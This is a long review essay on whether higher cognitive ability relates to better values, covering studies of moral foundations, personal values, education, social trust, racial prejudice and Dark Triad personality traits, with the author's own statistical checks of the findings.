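Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, used the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. According to the theory behind it, moral judgements rest on a few kinds of intuition, called foundations, which are available in every culture but vary in strength. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, list the 36 statements. Respondents rate how well each one describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Each foundation has six statements, such as these, in shortened form:

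| Foundation | Example |
|---|---|
| Care | Compassion for people who are suffering is one of the most important virtues |
| Equality | Society would have fewer problems if people had the same income |
| Proportionality | People who work harder should end up with more money |
| Loyalty | Everyone should love their own community |
| Authority | Obedience to parents is an important virtue |
| Purity | Chastity is an important virtue |

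Zakharin and Bates treated care and equality as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and the other four as "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, reports that 802 people answered the questionnaire in the first study, and 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second study, 857 new participants completed the questionnaire and tests in one session, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

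Higher scorers endorsed all six foundations less. For the individualizing foundations, the coefficient for general intelligence was −0.19 in the first study and −0.18 in the second. For the binding foundations, it was −0.24 and −0.25. If we read these coefficients as correlations, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen adults gives care and equality lower ratings about 56% of the time. Many participants dropped out halfway through the first study, but dropout can't explain the result, because the second study didn't have this problem and found almost the same thing.

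Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, studied 15,552 Australians who took the tests as part of a job application. They used a 57-item questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten basic values. Each item briefly describes a person, and respondents say how similar that person is to them. An item for benevolence might describe someone who thinks it is important to look after close friends, and one for tradition might describe someone who thinks the same of keeping up family customs.

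Higher scorers gave more weight to benevolence, universalism (which includes tolerance and the protection of all people) and self-direction (independent thought and action). They gave less weight to security, tradition and conformity. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes all of these relations as weak. In a sample this large, even a negligible correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant.

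So higher scorers in both countries cared less about tradition and obedience. The conflict is over concern for other people.

### Why the results might differ

One possible reason is that the British questionnaire measures how strongly people endorse each foundation, while Schwartz's theory is about priorities. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* explains that, in this theory, people rank their values by importance and trade them off against one another. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaires therefore often subtract a person's average rating from each of that person's scores.

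Suppose Ann rates both helping others and tradition at 5 out of 6, while Beth rates helping at 4 and tradition at 2. Ann rates helping higher, but Beth gives it more priority, because her rating for it is one point above her own average, while Ann's is equal to Ann's average. Higher scorers could likewise rate care lower than other people do and still put it further ahead of their other values.

The British results fit this idea only weakly. Someone one SD above average in intelligence would score about 0.19 SD below average on the individualizing foundations and 0.24 SD below on the binding ones. That person would give care and equality slightly more priority than the average person does, but the difference between the two scores, 0.05 SD (0.07 in the second study), is small enough to be due to chance.

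Another possibility is that less intelligent respondents are more inclined to agree with any statement. The British questionnaire has no reversed items, such as "people make too much fuss about suffering", so anyone who tends to agree gets higher scores on all six foundations. If this tendency correlated at 0.5 with each foundation score and at −0.4 with intelligence, it alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.20 between intelligence and each score. But −0.4 would be a strong relation. If the tendency correlated with intelligence at −0.2, it would produce only −0.10, about half of what Zakharin and Bates found for care and equality.

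The results for fairness also suggest that answering style matters. One equality statement recommends sharing rewards equally even if some people worked harder, while one proportionality statement recommends larger raises for more effort. It is difficult to agree strongly with both, although Atari and colleagues stress that equality and proportionality are not opposite ends of one scale and that a person can value both. If more intelligent people notice the tension and choose one side, their average ratings for both foundations will be lower, even if they care about fairness as much as anyone else.

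The questionnaires also measure different kinds of concern for others. All six equality statements are about sharing money, resources or rewards equally, so a person who wants generous help for the poor but doesn't mind large fortunes will get a low score. Two of the six care statements describe the respondent's own feelings, such as being pained when someone ignores another person's needs, but a person might support foreign aid on principle without feeling much when they read about a famine. *Competing for the same value segments?* explains that in Schwartz's scheme, benevolence concerns people one has frequent personal contact with, while universalism extends to people far away.

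The Australians were applying for jobs, so they also had a reason to make a good impression, and more intelligent applicants may be better at guessing what employers want to read. This could explain their higher benevolence scores. It explains their lower conformity scores less well, because most employers presumably like staff who follow rules.

Zakharin and Bates favour what they call the Morality Suppression Model, in which higher cognitive ability weakens moral intuitions. Dolan suggests this happens because analytical thinking makes people less emotionally engaged. If this effect were strong, more intelligent people should be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, but Bostyn and colleagues found no such relation. The Swedish men with higher test scores also rated themselves as more altruistic. The British finding is probably real, since it replicated closely, but it is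 weak evidence that intelligent people care less about suffering.

### Education and conventional values

Hedrih reports that benevolence, universalism and self-direction were related only to crystallized intelligence, which the Australian researchers measured with a verbal test. Fluid intelligence was related only to security and tradition. If reasoning ability alone led people to value others' welfare, fluid intelligence should have been related to benevolence. Education, which also raises verbal scores, might explain the difference.

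Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024) examined education more directly in *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, using families from a long-running twin study in Minnesota. Their questionnaire asked about obscenity, religious authority and strict parental discipline, according to Petrova (2026) in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*. High scorers hold conventional values.

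The researchers first looked at 3,291 middle-aged parents. More intelligent parents held clearly less conventional values among those who had attended college, but the relation was fairly weak among those who had stopped after high school.

This could have arisen in several ways, so Isen and colleagues also followed 2,769 of the families' children, questioning them at 17, 24 and 29:

- At 17, intelligence was unrelated to conventional values. Teenagers who later went to a four-year university were slightly more conventional than the others.
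- Those who never attended college became slightly more conventional during their twenties, and their intelligence did not predict how their views changed.
- Those who attended college became less conventional, and the most intelligent students changed the most. The pattern was strongest among people who went on to graduate or professional school.

If intelligent people rejected convention just because they saw its flaws, a relation between intelligence and conventional values should have appeared by 17, or at least by 29 among those who didn't go to college. Seventeen-year-olds might still be repeating their parents' views, but that explanation is less convincing at 29. A better objection is that few very intelligent people skip college, so the narrower range of intelligence in that group may have hidden a relation.

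*Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* found a similar pattern. The relation between intelligence and religiosity was weaker in samples of people too young for college than in college students or the general population.

Isen and colleagues argue that colleges try to teach students to question tradition, and that brighter students understand the lesson better. They propose an interaction, in which the same education has a larger effect on more intelligent students. This differs from the view that intelligence gets people into college and college then changes everyone equally.

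But the researchers did not assign anyone to college at random. More intelligent students may have gone to more progressive universities or chosen different courses. People who skip college often marry and have children earlier, which might make them more conventional. The participants were also mostly white people from one region of the United States.

The students may have learned how to question moral claims, or simply learned new ones. Broćić and Miles (2021), in *College and the “Culture War”*, provide some evidence from four waves of a survey of young Americans. Higher education made most students' moral concerns more liberal, but it also made students more inclined to believe in absolute moral truths. The effects were strongest in the humanities, arts and social sciences and among graduate students. If college mainly taught students to doubt, we might expect them to become more relativist.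 The result fits better with students adopting new convictions, though some may have done so because they heard good arguments.

Petrova mentions a less flattering explanation, that intelligent people are better at recognising which views are prestigious and adjusting what they say to match. The questionnaires can't distinguish this from a sincere change of mind. Intelligent people's views also don't necessarily differ much from those of their peers. PsyPost's *High IQ men tend to be less conservative than their average peers* reports that adults identified as gifted in childhood had largely the same political outlook as others, except that the gifted men were less conservative.

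### Where education teaches other values

We could test whether intelligent students discover better values or absorb the values around them by studying a university that teaches obedience to religious or political authority. The brightest students there should become the most obedient if they mainly absorb what they are taught, but should be the hardest to convince if they discover values for themselves. American universities don't allow this test, because both explanations predict that the brightest students will become more liberal there.

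The closest available evidence is about education, not intelligence. *The Variable Effects of Education on Liberal Attitudes* (1985) used survey data on antisemitism from the United States, West Germany, France and Austria. It found that the liberalising effect of education was not universal and varied with the countries' liberal-democratic form of government and religious diversity. This supports the idea that what people learn from education depends on their society. But variation in the strength of the effect doesn't show that it can reverse, and all four countries were democracies by 1985. Repeating the Minnesota study at universities with a traditional or authoritarian outlook would be a much better test.

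Even if bright students mostly absorb the values around them, those values may still be good. People learn chemistry from teachers too, and that doesn't make chemistry any less true. But if intelligent people share a value because they went to similar universities, their agreement is much weaker evidence for it than if each had reached it independently.

### Choosing a moral yardstick

Suppose future studies settle every dispute about questionnaires and show that intelligent people value tolerance more and obedience less. We would still have to assume that tolerance matters more than obedience to conclude that intelligent people have better values. A devout traditionalist could accept all the data and conclude that intelligence makes people morally worse.

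In the two main studies, if morality means only concern for other people, higher scorers come out as more moral in Australia and less moral in Britain. They come out as less moral in both countries if it means only respect for tradition and authority. Someone who values concern for others and tradition equally would need the exact sizes of the Australian correlations, and a way to weigh them against each other, to decide whether higher scorers there are more moral.

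It would be circular to let intelligent people set the standard for better values, even though they are good at reasoning. If better values are by definition the ones intelligent people hold, then they will have better values whatever they believe.

Using wise people as the standard doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to decide which answers count as wise. *Wisdom and value orientations* found that people who scored higher on a wisdom questionnaire valued universalism (r = 0.33), self-direction (0.32) and benevolence (0.23) more, and conformity (−0.33) and security (−0.27) less. This closely resembles the pattern among intelligent Australians. But the link may be, in the words of the paper's subtitle, "just a projection of our own beliefs". Psychologists have spent many years at universities, and may well have built their own values into the test.

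This is less of a problem where nearly everyone agrees. Few people think it is good to injure strangers for fun, so a criminologist can count assaults without first defending a theory of ethics. People disagree much more about whether chastity and equal incomes are good.

We can also ask whether intelligent people's values depend less on factual mistakes. One purity statement in the British questionnaire is that people should choose natural medicines over chemically identical ones made by humans. Someone who agrees because they expect the natural version to be healthier has made a mistake about chemistry. Intelligence might help them correct it, which would improve their view by their own standards. But the correction wouldn't persuade someone who already knows the medicines are identical and values naturalness for its own sake.

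## Social trust and prejudice

When asked about other people, those who score higher on intelligence tests tend to say they trust strangers more and to express less racial prejudice. Either tendency could be a sign of goodwill, but both have other explanations.

### The standard trust question

Surveys usually measure trust by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. Researchers call this generalized trust, to distinguish it from trust in family and friends. *Adolescent Core Self-Evaluation and Adult Interpersonal Trust* (Adamecz and Kiss, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that survey answers reflect beliefs about how others behave, whereas the money people risk in a trust game also depends on their preferences.

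Trust is a doubtful measure of morality, because people can be more or less honest than they believe others to be. *Generalized Trust and Intelligence in the United States* (Carl and Billari, 2014) cites research showing that trusting people volunteer more, but trust is at most a rough sign of how someone treats others.

Carl and Billari used the General Social Survey, which has questioned representative samples of American adults since 1972. They had two measures of intelligence. One was a ten-word vocabulary test, which correlates at 0.71 with an American military IQ test. The other was the interviewer's opinion of how well the person had understood the questions. The table gives the increase in the chance of trusting others, in percentage points:

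| Adjusted for | Each extra word correct | Good rather than poor understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.1 | 23.6 |
| Age, sex, race, language, education, income, marital status, region and year | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| All of these, plus parents' and spouse's education and circumstances at 16 | 3.5 | 10.5 |

After the first set of adjustments, someone who knew eight of the words was about 14 percentage points more likely to trust others than a similar person who knew four. Adjusting for education and income may also have removed part of the effect of intelligence.

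### Childhood scores and adult trust

Vocabulary and trust were measured in the same interview, so the American data can't show which came first. <br>

Sturgis, Read and Allum (2010), in *Does intelligence foster generalized trust?*, had the advantage of intelligence scores collected decades before trust was measured. In two British studies that follow people from birth, test scores at age 10 or 11 predicted trust in early middle age, even after adjusting for a broad range of other factors.

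Adamecz and Kiss returned to one of these groups, people born in a single week of April 1970. They combined 18 tests of mathematics, English and IQ, taken between the ages of 5 and 16, into one ability score. The cohort answered different trust questions at different ages:

| Age | Question | Difference in trust per SD of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | How much do you trust people in your local area? | 0.12 SD |
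| 42 | Standard question | 0.21 SD |
| 46 | Standard question | 0.12 SD |
| About 50, during the pandemic | How trusting are you, on an 11-point scale? | −0.01 SD |

These figures are adjusted for family background and for "core self-evaluation" at 16, which combines self-esteem, emotional stability and a sense of control over one's life. Without the adjustment for self-evaluation, the difference at 46 was 0.16 SD. About a quarter of the relation at that age therefore overlaps with self-evaluation at 16, which predicted adult trust about as well as ability did.

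In the last row, higher scorers were more likely to say that most people can be trusted, but they did not describe themselves as more trusting. Perhaps ability is related to people's opinion of others rather than to a trusting temperament. However, the pandemic may have affected the answers, and the difference in wording makes it hard to compare results across ages. The results at 46 also cover only 2,559 of the original 16,135 babies, though Adamecz and Kiss believe that the missing people don't explain their main findings.

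### Why intelligent people might trust more

Sturgis and colleagues argue that intelligent people judge character better, so they choose friends and business partners who don't let them down, and that these good experiences raise their opinion of people in general. Carl and Billari add that intelligent people may be better at spotting situations in which someone has a strong reason to cheat, such as when a large loan is due.

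Alternatively, intelligent people may live and work among more trustworthy people. Carl and Billari consider a version of this in which intelligent people deal with richer people who have less to gain from cheating. They find it implausible because the relation between intelligence and trust remains after many adjustments for social position. But a person's own income and education are only rough guides to how honest their neighbours and colleagues are, so the adjustments don't rule this out.

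Intelligent people might also trust others more because they can better afford to be cheated. Losing 500 dollars to a dishonest builder hurts a cleaner much more than a surgeon, so the cleaner has more reason to be careful. Income can't be the whole explanation, since more than half of the relation between intelligence and trust in the American data remained after Carl and Billari adjusted for income, education and other factors. But they did not adjust for savings, which matter more than income when someone has to absorb a loss.

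Chris Dawson's *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026) helps to test these ideas with a representative sample of 24,140 British adults who had taken tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning. Dawson classed a childhood as disadvantaged if at least two of four conditions applied by the age of 14: living outside a two-parent household, or having parents who had no qualifications, were unemployed or worked in routine jobs (Petrova, *Intelligence makes people more trusting*, 2026). Ability predicted trust in both groups, but only about half as strongly among people from disadvantaged homes. The difference remained after he adjusted for current socioeconomic circumstances.

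The result suggests that intelligent people learn from experience how far they can trust those around them. Where people often cheat, a good judge of character would learn to be careful. If intelligence simply made people think well of others, childhood circumstances should matter less. The University of Bath reports that the relation was also substantially weaker in poorer countries than in rich ones, which fits the same explanation. But Dawson tested ability in adulthood, so a hard childhood may already have affected the scores.

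Carl and Billari's own figures contain a similar difference. Each extra word went with 4.1 percentage points more trust among white Americans, but only 1.2 among Black Americans. When they used the interviewers' ratings instead, good understanding went with 16 points more trust among white respondents and 3 points less among Black respondents. Carl and Billari attribute the second result to a small sample and a noisy measure, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the sample included more than 4,000 Black respondents and the margin of error runs only from about −11 to +5 points. However intelligent they are, people who often face discrimination may have less reason to trust strangers.

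None of these explanations requires intelligent people to be kinder. A moral explanation might be that more intelligent people are more honest and assume others are too. Consistent with this, players with higher IQs in the one-shot trust game transferred more and returned more to generous partners. The trust surveys can't test this explanation because they don't record whether respondents are trustworthy.

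Genes could also affect both intelligence and trust. Sturgis, Read and colleagues (2010), in *A genetic basis for social trust?*, compared twins and attributed most of the variation in trust to genetic differences. This finding doesn't show that the same genes affect intelligence. Petrova notes that researchers still need genetically informed studies to separate inherited ability from the effects of childhood.

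### Childhood ability and adult racism

The same British cohorts provide well-known evidence on prejudice. In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, Hodson and Busseri (2012) proposed that lower cognitive ability leads to prejudice through right-wing ideology and through a lack of contact with people from other groups.

*Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* analysed 15,874 people born in 1958 or 1970 and found that children with lower general intelligence expressed more racism as adults. Conservative ideology accounted for most of the relation. Those born in 1958 took the intelligence tests at 11 and answered questions about social attitudes at 33 (Batty, 2010, *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment*). The analysis adjusted for education and socioeconomic status, so the lower scorers' shorter schooling alone doesn't explain the result.

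They used "conservative ideology" to mean social conservatism and respect for authority rather than views on taxes. Hodson suggests in Live Science's *Low IQ & Conservative Beliefs Linked to Prejudice* that such views appeal to people who struggle with complexity by offering structure and order. He also stresses that the groups overlap considerably, so nobody can infer a person's intelligence from their politics.

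In a smaller American analysis of 254 people with the same amount of education, those who were worse at abstract reasoning were more prejudiced against gay people. Authoritarian attitudes and a lack of contact with gay people explained part of this link, according to the abstract reproduced in *Dim minds and dark attitudes* (Bownds, 2012).

The link between ability and racism is better established than the claim that conservative ideology explains it. The British participants reported their ideology and racial attitudes in the same adult surveys, so prejudice might have led them to conservative views rather than the reverse, or their upbringing might have produced both.

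*The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of earlier studies. Cognitive ability correlated at −0.19 with prejudice across 23 studies (27,011 participants) and at −0.20 with right-wing attitudes across 67 studies (84,017 participants). The correlations were strongest for authoritarianism and for ethnocentrism, the tendency to favour one's own ethnic group.

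The pooled correlations allow a rough check of the ideological explanation. Ability correlates at −0.20 with right-wing attitudes. If it affected prejudice only through those attitudes, and they correlated at 0.5 with prejudice, ability and prejudice would correlate at −0.20 × 0.5 = −0.10, about half of what Onraet and colleagues found. To explain the full correlation, right-wing attitudes and prejudice would have to correlate at 0.95, which would make them almost the same thing. Authoritarianism could explain more than right-wing attitudes in general, since it correlates more strongly with ability.

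### Which groups people dislike

Most of these studies measured attitudes to ethnic minorities, immigrants or gay people. Liberals tend to be sympathetic to these groups, so if intelligent people are more socially liberal, they will look less prejudiced. Surveys about other groups might give a different result.

Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, tested this using a representative sample of 5,914 Americans and their feelings towards 24 groups. They defined prejudice as a negative feeling towards a group. For each group, they calculated whether people with higher verbal ability felt more or less negative towards it than those with lower ability. They then examined what the groups viewed more negatively by people with higher ability had in common, and did the same for the groups viewed more negatively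 by people with lower ability.

| | More disliked by lower scorers | More disliked by higher scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Atheists, gay men and lesbians, ethnic minorities | Christians, the military, big business |
| Perceived politics | Liberal | Conservative |
| Perceived lifestyle | Unconventional | Conventional |
| Perceived choice over membership | Lower | Higher |

The last three rows describe tendencies, and a group need not fit all of them. For instance, people can choose to be atheists. Brandt and Crawford found, as earlier studies had, that lower scorers were more negative toward groups like ethnic minorities, but they also found that higher scorers were more negative toward groups like big business. Averaged over all 24 groups, higher and lower scorers were about equally negative.

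In an interview with PsyPost, Brandt attributes the pattern to people disliking groups they see as different from themselves. This is compatible with Hodson and Busseri's results. If lower scorers are more conservative, they will tend to dislike groups they associate with liberals, and higher scorers those they associate with conservatives. Ability would then affect whom people dislike without making them more tolerant in general.

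Stewart-Williams concludes in *Intelligence and Prejudice* that intelligent people are just as prejudiced as others. But this conclusion rests on equal average ratings, which depend on which groups are in the survey. Suppose that people who score higher on intelligence tests rate every conservative group 5 points colder than lower scorers do, on a scale of 0 to 100, and every liberal group 5 points warmer. If the survey includes 12 groups of each kind, the two averages are equal. If it includes 16 conservative and 8 liberal groups, the same feelings make higher scorers 1.7 points colder on average.

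Disliking big business is also not obviously as bad as disliking an ethnic minority. Someone might dislike large companies because of how they treat their workers, and managers can leave a company in a way that people can't leave their ethnic group. This doesn't excuse every dislike among higher scorers. It is unfair, for example, to assume that a colleague is stupid or intolerant because she is a Christian. Brandt and Crawford's results therefore count against the claim that intelligence produces general tolerance, but not against the link between higher intelligence and lower racial prejudice.

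The ability measure was also narrow. Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016) that it was essentially a vocabulary test, and that he and Crawford wanted to see whether the findings would hold with other tests and other groups.

### Racial equality in principle and in policy

Intelligent people may also be better at recognising which answers sound racist. The sociologist Geoffrey Wodtke examined this possibility using General Social Survey answers from over 44,000 white Americans, collected between 1972 and 2010. He compared their verbal ability with their attitudes to Black people, integration and policies meant to reduce racial inequality (The Society Pages, 2016).

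White people with higher scores expressed less prejudice, supported integration more often and were more likely to acknowledge discrimination. But they were no more likely to support policies meant to reduce segregation and discrimination. The University of Michigan's *Smart enough to know better* describes an earlier version of the research, in which they were no more likely to support open housing laws, which forbid sellers to turn away buyers because of their race. They were less likely than lower scorers to support affirmative action or busing, the practice of transporting children to other schools to reduce segregation.

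The Society for the Study of Social Problems' *Are Smart People Less Racist?* reports that 71% of high-scoring white people recognised that Black people faced discrimination in getting jobs, but only 12% supported racial preferences. The press release concludes that high and low scorers share racist attitudes, and that high scorers just know not to admit them.

That conclusion goes too far, because people can oppose these policies for reasons other than prejudice. A parent might reject busing because it means a long journey to school, and someone else might believe employers should never consider race. A column in The Royal Gazette points out that some opponents may prefer race-neutral policies that would still benefit Black communities disproportionately.

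Intelligent Americans may also be more sceptical of government intervention in general. Carl (2014) cites evidence that they are less likely to agree that the government should provide a job for everyone who wants one. If higher scorers were both less prejudiced and more sceptical of intervention, their scepticism could offset the effect of their lower prejudice and leave their support for racial policies no higher than anyone else's. This would produce Wodtke's pattern without any hidden racism.

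This reply is more convincing for affirmative action than for open housing laws. Those laws only prohibit a form of discrimination that higher scorers say they oppose, without giving anyone a preference or busing children across town. Some people might still object that owners should be free to sell to whomever they like. To separate such principles from prejudice, researchers could ask the same people about similar policies for other groups, such as poor white families. Scepticism of government alone probably wouldn't explain why someone supports help for those families but rejects the same help for Black families.

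Wodtke's comparison of generations tests more directly whether intelligence itself reduces prejudice. According to The Royal Gazette, among the oldest white participants, who were born around 1910, the more intelligent did not hold more positive views of Black people. The Journalist's Resource also reports that high scorers born early in the twentieth century expressed attitudes akin to "old-fashioned racism". If reasoning ability were enough to make people see what is wrong with racism, the more intelligent people in that generation should have been less prejudiced too.

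The later relation fits better with the idea that intelligent people learn the norms of their time faster, as the brightest students in Minnesota seem to have done at college. Intelligent people may also have responded to better evidence and arguments, since many scientists still taught that some races were inferior when white Americans born in 1910 were growing up. If so, intelligence could help people reject prejudice, but only once the case against it was widely available in their society.

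## Callous and manipulative personality traits

Questionnaires about values, trust and prejudice measure what people think of others. Personality questionnaires also cover how people treat others, including whether they use people and whether they feel bad about it. Much of this research concerns three traits that Paulhus and Williams named the Dark Triad in 2002. The last column gives invented examples of questionnaire statements.

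| Trait | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Calculated manipulation, with no firm moral standards | I hide my real reasons unless it pays to reveal them |
| Narcissism | Feeling superior, boasting and wanting to dominate | I deserve better treatment than most people |
| Psychopathy | Lack of remorse and empathy, impulsiveness, antisocial behaviour | I don't feel guilty when I hurt someone |

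Everyone falls somewhere on each scale, and people who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others. *The Dark Core of Personality* compares this overlap to g, the common factor behind scores on different mental tests.

### Evil geniuses or compensation

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested two opposite predictions. According to the "evil genius" hypothesis, intelligent people are more likely to be callous and manipulative, perhaps because they can better avoid the consequences of treating others badly. According to the "compensatory" hypothesis, less intelligent people manipulate others because they struggle to succeed in more respectable ways.

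O'Boyle and colleagues found support for neither prediction. They pooled 48 independent samples with 10,313 participants, and the traits' average correlations with intelligence ranged only from −0.05 to 0.03, with none statistically significant.

Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, pooled 143 studies and found much the same:

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Confidence interval | Participants |
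|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.07 | 1,901 |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.06 | 2,634 |
| Psychopathy | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.05 | 34,253 |

The result for psychopathy is statistically significant but tiny. If two people are picked at random, the more intelligent one is also the more psychopathic about 48% of the time. There is less evidence on the other two traits, and the method Michels used for them supports conclusions only about the studies included.

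Evil geniuses can exist even if the correlation is zero. If narcissism is unrelated to intelligence, about 2% of very narcissistic people will have an IQ above 130, the same share as in the general population. They may be more memorable than the rest. In 1941, the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed "good intelligence" among the features of psychopaths, and fictional killers like Hannibal Lecter have helped the idea persist.

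### The parts of psychopathy

Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, covered 94 studies and, unlike O'Boyle and colleagues, included prisoners and psychiatric patients. They also looked at parts of psychopathy separately. Factor 1 covers how people relate to others and what they feel, and Factor 2 impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Some studies split Factor 1 into an interpersonal side (such as charm and grandiosity) and an emotional side (such as a lack of remorse).

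| | Correlation with IQ | 95% confidence interval | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.04 | 83% |
| Factor 1 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.04 | 82% |
| – interpersonal side | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 | 87% |
| – emotional side | −0.16 | −0.27 to −0.05 | 83% |
| Factor 2 | −0.09 | −0.12 to −0.06 | 66% |

I² is the share of the variation between studies' results that chance doesn't explain. The high values mean the true correlation probably differs a lot between populations or questionnaires, so the averages could be misleading for any particular group.

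Factor 1 looks unrelated to intelligence, perhaps because its two sides have opposite links to intelligence that cancel out. On these figures, more intelligent people are slightly more likely to be charming and manipulative, and slightly less likely to be callous.

The positive result for the interpersonal side is doubtful, though. The same meta-analysis found correlations of −0.03 with verbal IQ and 0.05 with non-verbal IQ. If the two kinds of IQ correlate at 0.6, the correlation with full IQ should be about (−0.03 + 0.05)/√(2 + 2 × 0.6) = 0.01, not 0.14. The 0.14 probably reflects which 11 samples reported a full IQ score. Michels also found no relation with the interpersonal side.

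The result for the emotional side passes the same check. Its correlations with verbal and non-verbal IQ were −0.18 and −0.12, which imply about −0.17 for full IQ, close to the reported −0.16. This result bears more directly on moral motivation than the others on dark traits because it concerns whether people feel empathy and remorse. It suggests that more intelligent people are slightly less callous, but it is based on only 12 correlations, and most of the participants' scores probably came from prisons or clinics.

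The negative correlation with Factor 2 is easier to explain. The Psychopathy Checklist, the most common measure in these studies, counts early behaviour problems and poor long-term planning as signs of psychopathy, and people who score lower on intelligence tests are more likely to break the law. If offending correlates at −0.20 with IQ and at 0.5 with Factor 2, offending alone would produce a correlation of −0.10 between IQ and Factor 2, close to the −0.09 that Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found.

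This also explains why they found a relation when O'Boyle and colleagues didn't. O'Boyle and colleagues excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, and so left out many of the people with the most antisocial behaviour. Their sample was also smaller, so they were less likely to detect such a weak relation. The two estimates hardly conflict, since −0.07 is only just outside the range of averages they reported.

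Diagnoses based mainly on behaviour fit the same explanation. Intelligence correlated at −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder, which involves persistent disregard for other people's rights. Its correlation with conduct disorder, a similar diagnosis in children and teenagers, was −0.11 in the preprint and −0.13 in the published *European Journal of Personality* version.

Some questionnaires also count boldness as part of psychopathy, though researchers disagree about whether they should. Boldness correlated at 0.15 with IQ, but this is weak support for the evil genius hypothesis, since a bold person might also make a good firefighter.

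Intelligence could still affect how much harm callous people do, even if it is unrelated to how callous they are. The clinical studies that Frisell and colleagues mention suggest that more intelligent psychopaths are more violent. However, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018), an earlier version of the meta-analysis, mentions a study that found no relation between IQ and offending among psychopaths.

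### Samples that disagree

Michels obtained the raw data from seven studies of psychopathy with a total of 966 participants. In most of the studies, the correlation between psychopathy and IQ was around −0.1, but in the combined data it was −0.32. Michels suggests that each study covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relation.

However, differences between the samples could produce the same result. Suppose two equally large samples each have a correlation of −0.1, but people in one average one standard deviation higher on psychopathy and one standard deviation lower on IQ than people in the other. The correlation in the combined data will be −0.28. If the samples differ because only one comes from a prison, the stronger correlation may be due more to who goes to prison than to psychopathy itself.

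Studying only prisoners, like studying only university students, can distort the correlation in the other direction. If low intelligence and psychopathy both make imprisonment more likely, intelligence and psychopathy could look unrelated among prisoners, or even positively related, when they are negatively related outside prison.

For Machiavellianism, the main conflicting finding supports the evil genius hypothesis. Kowalski and colleagues found that more Machiavellian people scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence. This is less surprising given that O'Boyle and colleagues found a weak positive correlation among students (0.08) and a weak negative one in other samples (−0.04). With 150 participants, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.16 either way, so some studies will find a positive relation by chance.

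Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) measured sadism (enjoying other people's pain or humiliation) instead of psychopathy in *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, published by the organisation Clearer Thinking. Among 701 people, IQ correlated at −0.24 with sadism and −0.20 with narcissism, but only −0.02 with Machiavellianism. The margin of error is about 0.07, so chance can't explain the difference between the narcissism result and the average of 0.02 that Michels found.

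A few careless participants could have caused much of this. Most people reject statements about enjoying cruelty, so anyone who clicks at random will look unusually sadistic and also do badly on the intelligence test. Suppose that 5% of participants answer carelessly and average 3 standard deviations higher on sadism and 2 lower on IQ than everyone else. Even if sadism and intelligence are unrelated among the careful participants, the correlation in the whole sample will be about −0.22.

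Random answers would have less effect on traits for which ordinary people already score near the middle of the scale, which might explain why Machiavellianism showed no relation. But this explanation only works if enough careless participants remained in the sample, and the relation with sadism may be real. The meta-analyses covered traits other than sadism, so this correlation doesn't contradict them.

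### Would a clever manipulator admit it?

People who are good at manipulating others may hide it on a questionnaire. If more intelligent people are better at recognising which answers look bad, their reported scores will be too low, and a real positive correlation between intelligence and manipulativeness could disappear. For example, if skill at giving favourable answers correlated at 0.2 with intelligence and at −0.5 with reported Machiavellianism, it would lower the observed correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism by about 0.10, enough to make a true correlation of 0.10 look like zero.

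So the questionnaires can't rule out a weak evil genius effect. They are better evidence against a strong effect, since concealment would have to be much more closely related to intelligence to hide it. The same bias could also help explain the negative correlations that Erceg and colleagues found.

O'Boyle and colleagues recommend asking people who know the participants instead. This would help with narcissism in particular, because narcissists have an inflated view of themselves. They also tend to overrate their own intelligence, so a study that used self-ratings instead of intelligence tests could find a false link between intelligence and narcissism. A trained rater scores the Psychopathy Checklist, so it depends less on what people admit, although a clever psychopath might fool the rater too.

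### Agreeableness and honesty-humility

A person can score low on dark traits without being particularly kind or helpful. Other personality questionnaires measure positive traits, such as agreeableness, which includes compassion and trust, and honesty-humility, which includes sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed.

According to research that Michels cites, honesty-humility is unrelated to cognitive ability, and the Big Five personality traits, including agreeableness, are usually only weakly related to it. Low honesty-humility seems to account for most of what the Dark Triad traits have in common. If so, we would expect the Dark Triad to be nearly unrelated to intelligence, as the meta-analyses found.

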